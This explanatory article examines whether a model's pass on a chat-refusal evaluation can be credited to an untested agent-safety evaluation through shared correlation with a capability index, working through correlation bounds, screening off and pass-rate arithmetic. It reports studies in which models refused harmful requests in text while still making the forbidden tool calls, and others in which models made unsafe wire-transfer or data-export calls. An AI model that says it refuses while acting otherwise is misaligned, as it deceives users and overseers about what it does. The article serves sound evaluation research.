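# When passing one AI evaluation is evidence about another that shares only a reference benchmark

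## What does it mean to credit a model with an evaluation it has not taken?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text and reply in text. Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations in decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments.

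There are far more evaluations than anyone runs on a single model, so it is tempting to fill the gaps using results already available. For example, if a model has passed evaluation X but has not taken evaluation Y, someone might propose to credit it with passing Y because, across other models, scores on both X and Y tend to rise and fall with scores on a third test, benchmark Z.

### Evaluations, scores and passes

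The terms "evaluation" and "benchmark" have no settled meanings. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an AI testing network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines a benchmark more exactly, as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

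The metric yields a score, often a percentage. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the International Mathematical Olympiad to separate the steps from a score to a conclusion. If a system answers 15 of 20 olympiad questions correctly, that result is a measurement. Saying that the system is proficient at competition algebra is an interpretation, and saying that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human is a claim, which may or may not follow. Scores also carry sampling error, since a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different number. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

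A pass also requires a threshold, and GSM8K has no pass mark. Anyone who wants to base a decision on a test like this has to choose one, and the choice is usually somewhat arbitrary.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. A safety evaluation checks either that a model behaves acceptably or that it lacks some dangerous ability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes the underlying distinction as one between capabilities and propensities. A model may know how to instruct somebody in building a bioweapon and still refrain from doing it. Tests of dangerous ability measure only capabilities. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains in its teaching material that these tests give an upper bound on the risk, because a model that cannot do something will not do it, whatever its propensities.

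On a test of dangerous ability, a low score is the reassuring result, so a model "passes" by doing badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the model's results on two long virology tasks, which test whether it can design the process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. It also scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where the mark was the human expert average of 0.221. These high scores are bad safety results, and Anthropic took them as support for its view that the model may be able to help people with basic training make known weapons. The direction of a correlation therefore matters as much as its strength. If scores on a dangerous-ability test rise with general ability, a high general score is a reason to expect a fail.

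### A running case

One example of a source evaluation, X, is a test of refusals in chat that a model has passed. The tester sends the model harmful requests in ordinary conversation and counts how often it declines. Anthropic's version covers 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages and reports the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, scored 94.67% when reached directly through the programming interface and 99.53% on the consumer website, where Anthropic's standing instructions precede every conversation. With a pass mark of 95%, the model would have failed through the programming interface and passed on the website.

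The model also has a known value on the reference benchmark, Z, a capability index that summarizes general ability as a single number fitted to scores on many benchmarks. A real example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is using models that took several of them. The units are a convention, which Epoch AI set in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, a score of 150.

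The target evaluation, Y, which the model has not taken, tests for harmful behaviour as an agent. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and so takes actions as well as producing text. *AgentHarm* (2024) was an early test of this kind. A recent one, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), gave models tools from finance, healthcare, education and law, including tools for making wire transfers and changing a student's grade, and used 20 fixed rules to flag forbidden uses of them. A model's safety score is the share of runs in which no use is flagged.

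Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue against assuming that a model which declines a request in conversation would also decline to carry it out. An agent receives long, messy inputs instead of the short description in a chat test, its outputs are actions, it responds to an environment that changes as it works, and its internal processing may also differ. They concede that the evidence is preliminary. However, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models that were at the frontier early in the year and found that every one of them sometimes refused in text but made the tool calls anyway. One model, asked for clinical trial data, replied that it had to follow data protection protocols and in the same run called the tools that fetch and export the data.

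A model can also score well on Y at least partly because it tends not to use tools, as Command R 7B did in the study by Gupta and colleagues. It made unsafe tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five models tested. But it called a tool on only 11% of those requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Often someone should just run Y, but agent tests are expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, at thousands of dollars for some models, and described agent benchmarks as "becoming prohibitively expensive" for academic groups. A cheaper run with less computing power is a doubtful substitute, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability. Other tests take time and people. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*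 describes uplift studies, in which human testers attempt a task with and without the model's help. Anthropic notes that it may skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

Some tests cannot be shared by their owners. A model that has seen the questions in training can score higher than it deserves, so NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private. The US standards agency NIST has begun testing models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An outsider with only a model's published results can either infer its score on the private test or do without one. Some official rules allow a version of this inference.

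### What a correlation measures

A correlation summarises how two sets of scores move together across a group of models. In this example, five invented models have index values on a scale like Epoch's, and each model's agent test score is the percentage of harmful tasks in which it took no forbidden action.

| Model | Index value (Z) | Agent test score (Y) | Rank on Z | Rank on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
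| A | 130 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 135 | 65 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 140 | 60 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 145 | 85 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 150 | 90 | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation works on the scores themselves. For each model, take the distance of its index value from the average (140) and the distance of its agent score from the average (70), and multiply the two. Models that are high on both or low on both contribute positive products. The sum, scaled so that it always falls between −1 and 1, is the correlation:

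$$r = \frac{\sum (z_i - \bar z)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (z_i - \bar z)^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

Here the products add up to 500 and the squared distances add up to 250 and 1,150, so r is about 0.93. An r of 1 would mean that the five points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 would mean that they have no straight-line relation.

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks. It is 0.90 here because models B and C have swapped places and the other three are in order. The two measures can differ. If the five agent scores had been 10, 11, 12, 13 and 90, in the same order as the index, Spearman would be 1, but Pearson would drop to 0.73 because the points are far from a straight line.

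People have respectable precedent for reading such figures as evidence that two tests have something in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues, for example, that if several mathematics benchmarks really measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree.

### The inference, and how much it is supposed to deliver

The example also includes a sixth model, F, which refused 96% of harmful requests in chat, against a pass mark of 95%, and has an index value of 144. F has never taken the agent test, which has a pass mark of 75. In the example, a different group of models gave a correlation of 0.87 between chat refusal and the index. The argument is that chat refusal (X) correlates with the index (Z), the agent test (Y) also correlates with Z, and F passed X, so F should be credited with passing Y. Each measured correlation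 is a link, and crediting F with passing Y is a transfer.

In the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues, this is a claim about a different property from the one measured, inferred through an intermediate step. They ask for more evidence as the gap between the two properties widens. How much evidence the two links supply depends partly on their strength, because the correlations of X and Y with Z put only loose limits on the correlation between X and Y unless both correlations with Z are very high. It also depends on what "credit" means, which proposals to transfer a result often leave vague. It could mean any of the following.

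**F would rank well on Y.** This is the weakest claim. F's index value is between those of C and D, so F should land in the upper half of the table. Its exact place is uncertain, since B and C show that neighbours can swap, but a rough ranking is enough for some purposes, such as deciding which of twenty models to put through the expensive test first.

**F would score near a particular value on Y.** Predicting that value requires a fitted line, not just a correlation. For these five models, the line rises by two points of agent score for every point of index and passes through 70 at an index of 140, so it predicts 78 for F. Epoch AI does much the same with real data, fitting an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. The 78 comes entirely from F's index value. The calculation doesn't use F's pass on the chat test, which was supposed to be the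 reason for the credit.

**F would pass Y.** This is the most demanding of the three claims, and the one that regulators and people making release decisions would normally want to establish. The estimate of 78 is three points above the pass mark. But the line also predicts 70 for model C, which scored 60, and if the estimate for F were too high by the same amount, F would score 68 and fail. A strong correlation is of limited help because it depends on the order and spacing of the scores, not on how high they are. If every agent score in the table were 20 points lower, both correlations would be the same, but the best model would score 70 and none would pass.

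The correlation of 0.93 describes the five models as a group, but the credit goes to F in particular, and whoever deploys F will be relying on F's own behaviour. Model C is one of those five and is still ten points below the line, and we can't tell from the correlation whether F would be too. A higher correlation would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The same thing happens with real models. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused harmful requests in chat at almost the same rate, 75.3% and 76.0%. Given tools and the matching requests, Qwen made unsafe calls 54% of the time and Llama 29%. These are fairly old open models, and neither would have passed a demanding chat test, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the best current systems. Successive models from one developer can also diverge. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to its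 predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, in handling harmful requests, but found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably in cyber-related tests of the company's coding agent. Crediting Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6's agent result because the two looked alike in conversation would have erred on the cautious side, by underestimating how reliably Sonnet 5 refused.

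## What do two correlations with a reference benchmark imply about each other?

The case for crediting model F rests on two measured correlations with the capability index (Z), 0.87 for chat refusal (X) and 0.93 for the agent test (Y). Nobody has measured the correlation between X and Y, which is the one that matters. The two known correlations limit it to an exact range, but that range is wider than most people expect.

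Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues (2009), in *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient*, asked 279 students on introductory statistics courses in Madrid a question of this form. In one version, marks in mathematics correlated with marks in English, marks in English correlated with marks in French, and students had to say what this implied about mathematics and French. The two given correlations were both 0.3, both 0.5 or both 0.7. The third correlation could be zero or negative in every version, but 49% of the students answered that it must be positive, or even that it must be above 0.5. Only 13% chose exactly the right set of answers.

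### Correlations as angles

The limits are easiest to see geometrically. For each test, we take the scores of the same group of models, subtract their average and divide by their standard deviation, which puts every test on the same scale. With five models, we can treat each test's five scores as an arrow in five-dimensional space. The correlation between two tests is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

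In the running example, a correlation of 0.87 puts the arrow for X about 29.5 degrees from the arrow for Z, and 0.93 puts Y about 21.5 degrees from Z. If X and Y lie on opposite sides of Z, the angle between them is the sum, 51 degrees. If they lie on the same side, it is the difference, 8 degrees. The angle can't fall outside this range because, as Towsley, Pakianathan and Douglass (2011) prove, these angles obey the triangle inequality, which means the angle from X to Y is never larger than the angle from X to Z plus the angle from Z to Y. The unmeasured correlation between X and Y is therefore between 0.63 and 0.99, the cosines of 51 and 8 degrees.

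For links of any strength, call the correlation of X with Z a and the correlation of Y with Z b. The cosine of a sum or difference of two angles then gives

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; \rho_{XY} \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Castro Sotos and colleagues take these limits from a 2001 article by Langford, Schwertman and Owens in *The American Statistician*. According to Significance's *Correlation and causation explained*, that article's theorem is that the sum of the squares of the three correlations can't exceed 1 plus twice their product. Solving this inequality for the third correlation gives the limits above.

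A second derivation shows where the uncertainty comes from. On the common scale, split each model's score on X into the part that Z predicts and a residual, and do the same for Y:

$$X = aZ + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,E, \qquad Y = bZ + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,F$$

E and F are the residuals, rescaled to have the same spread as the scores and uncorrelated with Z. (This F has nothing to do with the model of that name.) Multiplying the two expressions and averaging over the models gives

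$$\rho_{XY} = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\rho_{EF}$$

Everything on the right is known except the correlation between the two residuals. It can be anything from −1 to 1, and those extremes produce the two limits. The links give no information about it, even when measured carefully. People who report the product of the links, ab, are assuming that the residuals are uncorrelated, which needs its own justification.

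If X and Y each correlate at 0.8 with the reference benchmark, the product is 0.64 and the square-root term is 0.36, so the correlation between X and Y could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1.00. At 0.7 the range is −0.02 to 1.00, and at 0.9 it is 0.62 to 1.00, which is much more useful. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* uses the same geometry to make the general point that when both angles are small, the square-root term is a product of two small numbers, so the third correlation must be close to the product of the other two.

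These limits also assume that all three correlations describe one group of models. In the running case the 0.87 came from a different group, so even the 0.63 depends on the two groups being alike. In *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, Safer and Watson (2008) ask how strong two correlations from separate studies must be to guarantee a third of a given size. If the two are equal, the formula requires each to be about 0.87 to guarantee a correlation of 0.5 between X and Y, and about 0.95 to guarantee 0.8.

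The same limits apply to Spearman correlations, because they are Pearson correlations computed on ranks. But the formula doesn't apply when one correlation with the reference benchmark is Pearson and the other is Spearman.

### When the third correlation has to be positive

The lower limit is above zero only if ab is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling leaves a simple condition for two positive links:

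$$a^2 + b^2 > 1$$

In terms of angles, the two must add up to less than 90 degrees. Two equal links therefore need to be above 0.707. One very strong link can make up for a weak one, but it has to be very strong indeed: 0.97 and 0.25 only just qualify. (Castro Sotos and colleagues offer 0.96 and 0.25 as a pair that would do, but those squares add up to 0.98.)

Squaring the correlations helps to explain the condition, because the square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. If both correlations are 0.7, X and Y each account for 49% of the variation in Z, and these could be two separate portions. Once the shares add up to more than 100%, they have to overlap. Among the students in Madrid, 64% of those who saw correlations wrongly thought that a positive association had to carry over, against 37% of those who saw shares of variation.

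The simplest counterexample is exactly on the boundary. Suppose chat scores and agent scores are unrelated and have the same variance, and someone adds them to make a "safety index". A reader's comment on *Correlation Isn't Necessarily Transitive* (Giles, 2015) gives the general form, C = A + B with A and B independent. The index correlates at 0.707 with each score, but passing one test would be no evidence about passing the other, because the two scores are unrelated.

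When Z is the sum of two equally spread scores X and Y, its arrow lies exactly halfway between theirs, and the correlation between X and Y is the lowest that their correlations with Z allow. If X and Y each correlate with Z at 0.6, for example, they correlate with each other at −0.28. Such an index is therefore the worst possible reference for correlations of a given strength, so it is important to check whether a composite index includes X and Y.

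Real data also include variables that each correlate positively with a third but negatively with each other. Castro Sotos and colleagues cite published figures on films, where longer films tended to have higher ratings (0.32) and later films tended to be longer (0.51), but later films tended to have lower ratings (−0.15). Langford, Schwertman and Owens used the New York Yankees' batting figures for the 2000 season. Triples correlated with base hits at 0.526 and base hits with home runs at 0.293, but triples correlated with home runs at −0.096. Removing one unusual player changed that last correlation to 0.067. In both examples, the two positive correlations are too weak to come near the a² + b² condition, so the results are not paradoxical.

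If one link is negative, the same condition guarantees a negative correlation between X and Y, as R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* explains. Suppose refusals in chat correlated with the index at 0.8 and safe behaviour as an agent correlated with it at −0.8. The correlation between the two tests would lie between −1.00 and −0.28, so a pass in chat would be a reason to expect a worse result on the agent test.

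The mathematician Terence Tao treated the question at length in a 2014 blog post, *When is correlation transitive?*. Dubrovskiy (2022), in *Quasi-Triangle Inequality for Absolute Correlation Distance*, cites that post and proves a rule that is useful when both correlations with the reference benchmark are strong. The third correlation, between the two evaluations themselves, falls short of 1 by at most twice the sum of the other two shortfalls. If both correlations with the benchmark are 0.9, their shortfalls sum to 0.2, so the third correlation is at least 0.6. The exact minimum is 0.62.

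### Adding a third link

Sometimes X and Y don't share a reference. Suppose the chat test correlates with one capability index, that index with a second, and the second with the agent test, each at 0.8. Each correlation corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. In the worst case the three angles add up to about 111 degrees, so the correlation between the chat test and the agent test could be as low as the cosine of that angle, about −0.35.

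Adding a third link of the same strength lowers the guaranteed minimum correlation from 0.28 to well below zero, even though the product of the three links, 0.51, still looks moderately encouraging. Three equal links guarantee a positive correlation only if each is above 0.866, the cosine of 30 degrees.

### From correlations to pass rates

A correlation of 0.64 doesn't say how often a model that passes X also passes Y. That depends on how the scores are distributed and where the pass marks are. The easiest case to work out is one in which scores on the two tests jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and each pass mark is at the median, so that half the models pass each test. Then

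$$P(\text{pass } Y \mid \text{pass } X) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Statisticians usually call this result Sheppard's theorem, although Stieltjes proposed it earlier, according to *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010). The geometric proof in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) uses angles again. It treats two correlated normal scores as measurements of one random arrow along two fixed directions, where the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the directions. A model is above the median on a test when its arrow falls on the positive side of that test's direction. The two results disagree only when the line at right angles to the arrow passes between the two directions, which has a probability equal to the angle divided by 180 degrees. At a correlation of 0.64, the angle is about 50 degrees, so 28% of the models that pass X fail Y.

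The table applies this to two equal links. It gives the lowest correlation between X and Y that the links allow and the product of the links. For each of these two values, it also gives the pass rate on Y among models that pass X. If X and Y were uncorrelated, that pass rate would be 50%.

| Each link | Lowest possible correlation | Product of links | Pass rate at the lowest | Pass rate at the product |
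|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 33% | 58% |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 49% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 59% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 71% | 80% |

Two links of 0.8, which many people would call strong, guarantee only that 59% of the models that pass X also pass Y, nine points better than a coin toss. If the residuals are uncorrelated, the figure is 72%, which still seems like weak evidence for a decision to release a model. For the chain of three links, the figure is 67% if the correlation equals the product of the links and 39% if it is as low as possible. In that worst case, a model that passes X is less likely to pass Y than one that fails X.

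Pass marks are rarely at the median, and a demanding one makes things worse. *COSTA* (2026), a paper on designing experiments in which the subjects affect each other, contains the calculation for any threshold that two normal variables share. If a proportion p of models passes each test, and the pass mark is t standard deviations from the average, the proportion that passes both is

$$P(\text{pass both}) = p^2 + \int_0^{\rho} \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1-r^2}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{1+r}\right) dr$$

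The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the integral is what the correlation adds. The exponential shrinks quickly as t moves away from the average, so the same correlation adds less there. If only the top 10% of models pass each test, 42% of the models that pass X also pass Y at a correlation of 0.64, and only 21% do at 0.28. Even a correlation of 0.8 between X and Y themselves gives only 56%.

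This happens because high scorers on one test tend to be closer to the average on the other. If the pass mark is set at the top 10%, a model must score 1.28 standard deviations above the mean to pass, and the models that pass X score 1.75 above it on average. At a correlation of 0.64, their expected score on Y is 0.64 times that, or 1.12, which is below the mark. If the pass mark is the median, the models that pass X average only 0.80 and their expected score on Y is 0.51, which is well above the mark of zero. With the top-10% mark, passing X still raises the chance of passing Y from 10% to 42%, but failure remains more likely.

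Lenient pass marks create a different problem, which is probably more common in safety testing. If 90% of models pass each test and the correlation is again 0.64, then 94% of the models that pass X also pass Y, compared with 90% of all models. Of the models that fail Y, which are the ones the test is meant to find, 58% pass X.

Real scores may not follow a normal distribution. Refusal rates, for example, can bunch up near 100%. Two tests with a given correlation could therefore agree more or less often near the pass mark than these figures imply, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

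### Noise in the scores

All of this treats a and b as known, but they are estimates, and several things distort them. The first is noise. If a model's score changes from one run to the next, some of the differences between models are accidental, and accidental differences on one test don't match those on another. This pulls the measured correlation towards zero. The size of the effect depends on each test's reliability, which Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define as the share of the differences that would reappear if the measurement were repeated with fresh randomness. The measured correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the two reliabilities' product:

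$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{rel}_X \times \text{rel}_Z}$$

If two tests have a true correlation of 0.9 and each has a reliability of 0.8, their measured correlation is 0.72. When X and Y each have a measured correlation of 0.72 with the reference benchmark, their measured correlation with each other must be at least 0.04. With the true correlations of 0.9, the correlation between their noise-free scores must be at least 0.62. To correct for unreliability, Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities.

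Li and Ni show that this correction can produce impossible correlations. They took two measures of how hard an image is for a model to learn, computed them over two training runs, and correlated them within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by them produced correlations above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes. The largest was about 24,000. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of their plausible range, which keeps the correction small. Each of their classes had about 500 images. A comparison of AI evaluations may have only a dozen or two models, so its reliability estimates are likely to be even less precise.

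Even a sound correction only estimates how the tests would correlate if the scores contained no noise. F's 96% in chat is a single noisy result, one point above the pass mark, and correcting the correlation doesn't make that result more certain.

Noise can also push a correlation up. Li and Ni found that the errors in their two measures had a correlation of 0.28 when both measures came from the same training run. This could also happen when one laboratory runs X and Z with the same prompts and settings, because those settings can favour particular models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 points higher than Qwen2-1.5B when the prompt contained no worked examples, and 16.6 points lower when it contained two. If the settings affect scores on X and Z in the same way, but not scores on Y, the correlation between X and Z will overstate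 how well results transfer between them.

### Too few models, or models too much alike

A correlation from a small group of models is imprecise even if every score is exact. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared fifteen models and estimated the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero, which is precise enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. It cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models. Strong correlations are somewhat more stable, but on the usual approximation for normal scores, a measured 0.8 from fifteen models still has a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.93. If X and Y each had a correlation of 0.49 with the reference benchmark, their correlation with each other could be as low as −0.52. If both correlations were 0.93, it would be at least 0.73. The invented 0.93 between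 the agent test and the index comes from only five models, and its interval runs from roughly 0.3 to nearly 1.

The range of models matters as much as their number. Suppose that a test correlates with the index at 0.8 in a group that runs from small, old models to the newest ones. In a narrower group, where index values are half as spread out, the part of the test score that the index predicts also has half the spread, but the residual is as large as before. The correlation drops to 0.55, although the relation between the test and the index hasn't changed. If both tests' correlations with the index drop this way, the guaranteed minimum correlation between the tests falls from 0.28 to −0.38. Conversely, adding enough weak models to the sample can raise a mediocre correlation to a high one.

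*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that very small benchmarks made from a few questions of a larger one agree with the full benchmark about which of two models is better more often when the two are far apart in performance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the average correlation across the subtasks of BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing what model size alone could explain.

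Changing the group of models can even reverse a correlation. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, correlated at about 0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size and caution that the negative figure is specific to that group. They also prove that, within such a group, no weighted average of benchmarks with positive weights can correlate above 0.42 with both. The same limit follows from the angles, since a correlation of −0.64 puts MATH and MuSR about 130 degrees apart. Any reference is therefore at least 65 degrees from one of them, and the cosine of 65 degrees is 0.42.

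The relevant correlations for a transfer are those among models similar to the one being assessed. If F is a frontier model, a leaderboard full of small open models may overstate both a and b. Restricting the sample to frontier models removes that problem but usually leaves only a handful of models, which makes the estimates of a and b less precise.

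## What must be true of the reference benchmark for the credit to hold?

In the running case, the product of the two links is about 0.81. This is the correlation between the chat test (X) and the agent test (Y) if the capability index (Z) screens off X from Y, meaning that among models with the same value of Z, the result on X doesn't help predict Y. Suppose twenty models all have an index value of 144, and ten of them passed the chat test. If the index screens off X from Y, those ten should do no better on the agent test than the ten that failed, apart from chance. The term "screening off" comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, as *Screening off generalized* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2021) recounts.

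Screening off leaves the two residuals uncorrelated (the partial correlation is zero), so only the product ab remains. Strictly, screening off is a stronger condition, because it rules out any relation among models with equal Z, not just a linear one. For example, among models with equal Z, those that pass the chat test might have more variable agent scores with the same average. The residuals would be uncorrelated, but the pass rates could still differ. The two conditions are equivalent when the scores are jointly normal.

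If the index screens off one evaluation from the other, model F's pass in chat adds nothing, because F's index value is already known. The pass would be useful only for a model with no index value, as a clue to what that value might be. F can get extra credit for the pass only if the residuals are positively correlated, which is a further claim that the two links don't support.

### Two separate datasets can't test it

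Economists had the same problem when merging surveys. The National Research Council's *Improving Information for Social Policy Decisions* (1991) reviews one approach, statistical matching. An analyst has one file containing Z and X and another containing Z and Y, with few or no people in both. The analyst joins each record in the first file to a record in the second with a similar Z. The merged file looks as if somebody had measured all three variables on the same people.

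Suppose one file has income and education, and the other has income and capital gains. The procedure pairs people more or less at random within each income band, so education and capital gains will look unrelated within a band even if educated people actually own more shares than others with the same income. The economist Christopher Sims made this objection in 1972 to a file that Benjamin Okner had built from a household survey and tax returns. Sims argued that Okner's method implicitly assumed the unshared variables were independent once the shared ones were fixed.

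Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Kadane's *Some Statistical Problems in Merging Data Files* (1978) shows that for jointly normal variables, enough records in the two files determine everything except the covariance between X and Y. Within the range that the links allow, more records don't change the probabilities someone initially assigned to the possible values of that covariance. Kadane writes that "information cannot be created by the merging process where none existed before". Testing another thousand models on chat and the index, and a different thousand on the agent test and the index, would give very precise values of a and b but no evidence about screening off.

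Some statisticians have defended the assumption in particular cases, as Jon Peck did for Okner's files, which shared family and age details as well as income. The more the shared variables explain, the smaller any relation they miss can be. A single capability index provides rather little shared information by that standard.

The National Research Council concluded that matching on this assumption without evidence for it is "very likely to misinform". It recommended building three merged files, one each with zero, negative and positive residual correlation, and checking whether the conclusions change. We can apply the same check to the running case. With normal scores and both pass marks at the median, 80% of the models that pass the chat test also pass the agent test if the residuals are uncorrelated. That share falls to 76% if the residual correlation is −0.5 and rises to 86% if it is 0.5.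 The differences are modest because the links we invented are strong. If both links were 0.8, the shares would be 65%, 72% and 81% for residual correlations of −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

Ridder and Moffitt (2007), in *The Econometrics of Data Combination*, call the independence assumption strong. Without it, they offer bounds, which can be narrowed by adding restrictions on how the variables relate. Official statisticians still use the assumption to combine European data on income, consumption and wealth. But Rioboo Leston and Oehler, in *Overcoming the Conditional Independence Assumption in matching income, consumption and wealth*, warn that it may be false and is difficult to test. For AI evaluations, the direct remedy is to find models that have taken both X and Y.

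### A table of 100 models

Release decisions usually depend on whether a model passes or fails, and the problem is simpler in that case. In an invented example of 100 models, half score high on the reference benchmark and half score low.

| | Pass both | Pass only X | Pass only Y | Pass neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on Z | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Low on Z | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

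Half of all the models are high on Z, compared with 60% of the 50 that pass X. Half of all the models pass Y, compared with 60% of those high on Z. So passing X is evidence of being high on Z, and being high on Z is evidence of passing Y. Yet only 10 of the 50 models that pass X (20%) also pass Y, compared with 80% of those that fail X.

An analyst with two separate datasets would never see this. One dataset would show that 30 of the high models and 20 of the low ones pass X, and the other would show the same numbers for Y. These counts would not change if the same 50 models passed both tests. The links are therefore compatible with any pass rate on Y from 20% to 100% among the models that pass X. Under screening off, 60% of the 30 high models that pass X would pass Y, and so would 40% of the 20 low ones. That makes 26 of 50, or 52%, barely above the base rate of 50%.

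These are weak links, equivalent to correlations of 0.2, and stronger ones limit how much X and Y can disagree. If each test's result matched the high or low label for 90% of the models, X and Y could disagree on at most 20% of them, and at least 80% of the models that pass X would pass Y. But 90% agreement requires a very strong link, a correlation of about 0.95 for normally distributed scores split at the median.

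### The conditions under which support carries over

Philosophers say that one claim supports another if it makes the other more probable. Support isn't transitive, and Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* illustrates this with a deck of cards. Learning that a card is a heart makes it more probable that the card is red, and learning that it is red makes it more probable that it is a diamond, but learning that it is a heart rules out its being a diamond.

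Tomoji Shogenji's *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) proves that support does carry over if the middle claim screens off the first from the last. Let X and Y now stand for passing the two tests, Z for being high on the reference, and Z with a bar for being low. The condition is

$$P(Y \mid X, Z) = P(Y \mid Z) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Y \mid X, \bar Z) = P(Y \mid \bar Z)$$

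The proof is short. The models that pass X are a mixture of high and low ones, so their pass rate on Y is a weighted average:

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X, Z)\,P(Z \mid X) + P(Y \mid X, \bar Z)\,P(\bar Z \mid X)$$

Screening off lets us drop the X from both pass rates on the right. The overall pass rate, P(Y), is then an average of the same two rates with different weights, P(Z) and the probability of being low. Subtracting one average from the other leaves

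$$P(Y \mid X) - P(Y) = \big[P(Y \mid Z) - P(Y \mid \bar Z)\big]\,\big[P(Z \mid X) - P(Z)\big]$$

If both links are positive, both brackets are positive, so passing X must raise the chance of passing Y. In the example, the brackets are 0.2 and 0.1, and their product, 0.02, is the difference between 50% and 52%.

Roche's weaker condition replaces each "equals" with "is at least":

$$P(Y \mid X, Z) \ge P(Y \mid Z) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Y \mid X, \bar Z) \ge P(Y \mid \bar Z)$$

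The proof still works, because dropping the X can now only lower the weighted average. In one of Roche's examples, adapted from Shogenji, the Dalai Lama tells someone in Hindi that he lives in India. Living in India makes it more likely that he speaks Hindi. Screening off fails because the statement makes this more likely still, even for a listener who already knows where he lives, and that extra support is helpful.

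This is probably the more realistic condition for safety tests. If a developer's safety training improves both refusals in chat and restraint with tools, then among equally capable models, those that pass X will be more likely than the rest to pass Y. But if developers have limited time, and those that concentrate on chat do less work on agents, then models that pass X will be less likely to pass Y than equally capable models that fail X. Roche's condition fails in that case, and it also fails by a wide margin in the table. Of the high models, 60% pass Y, but only a third of those that pass X do. Of the low models, 40% pass Y, but none of those that pass X do.

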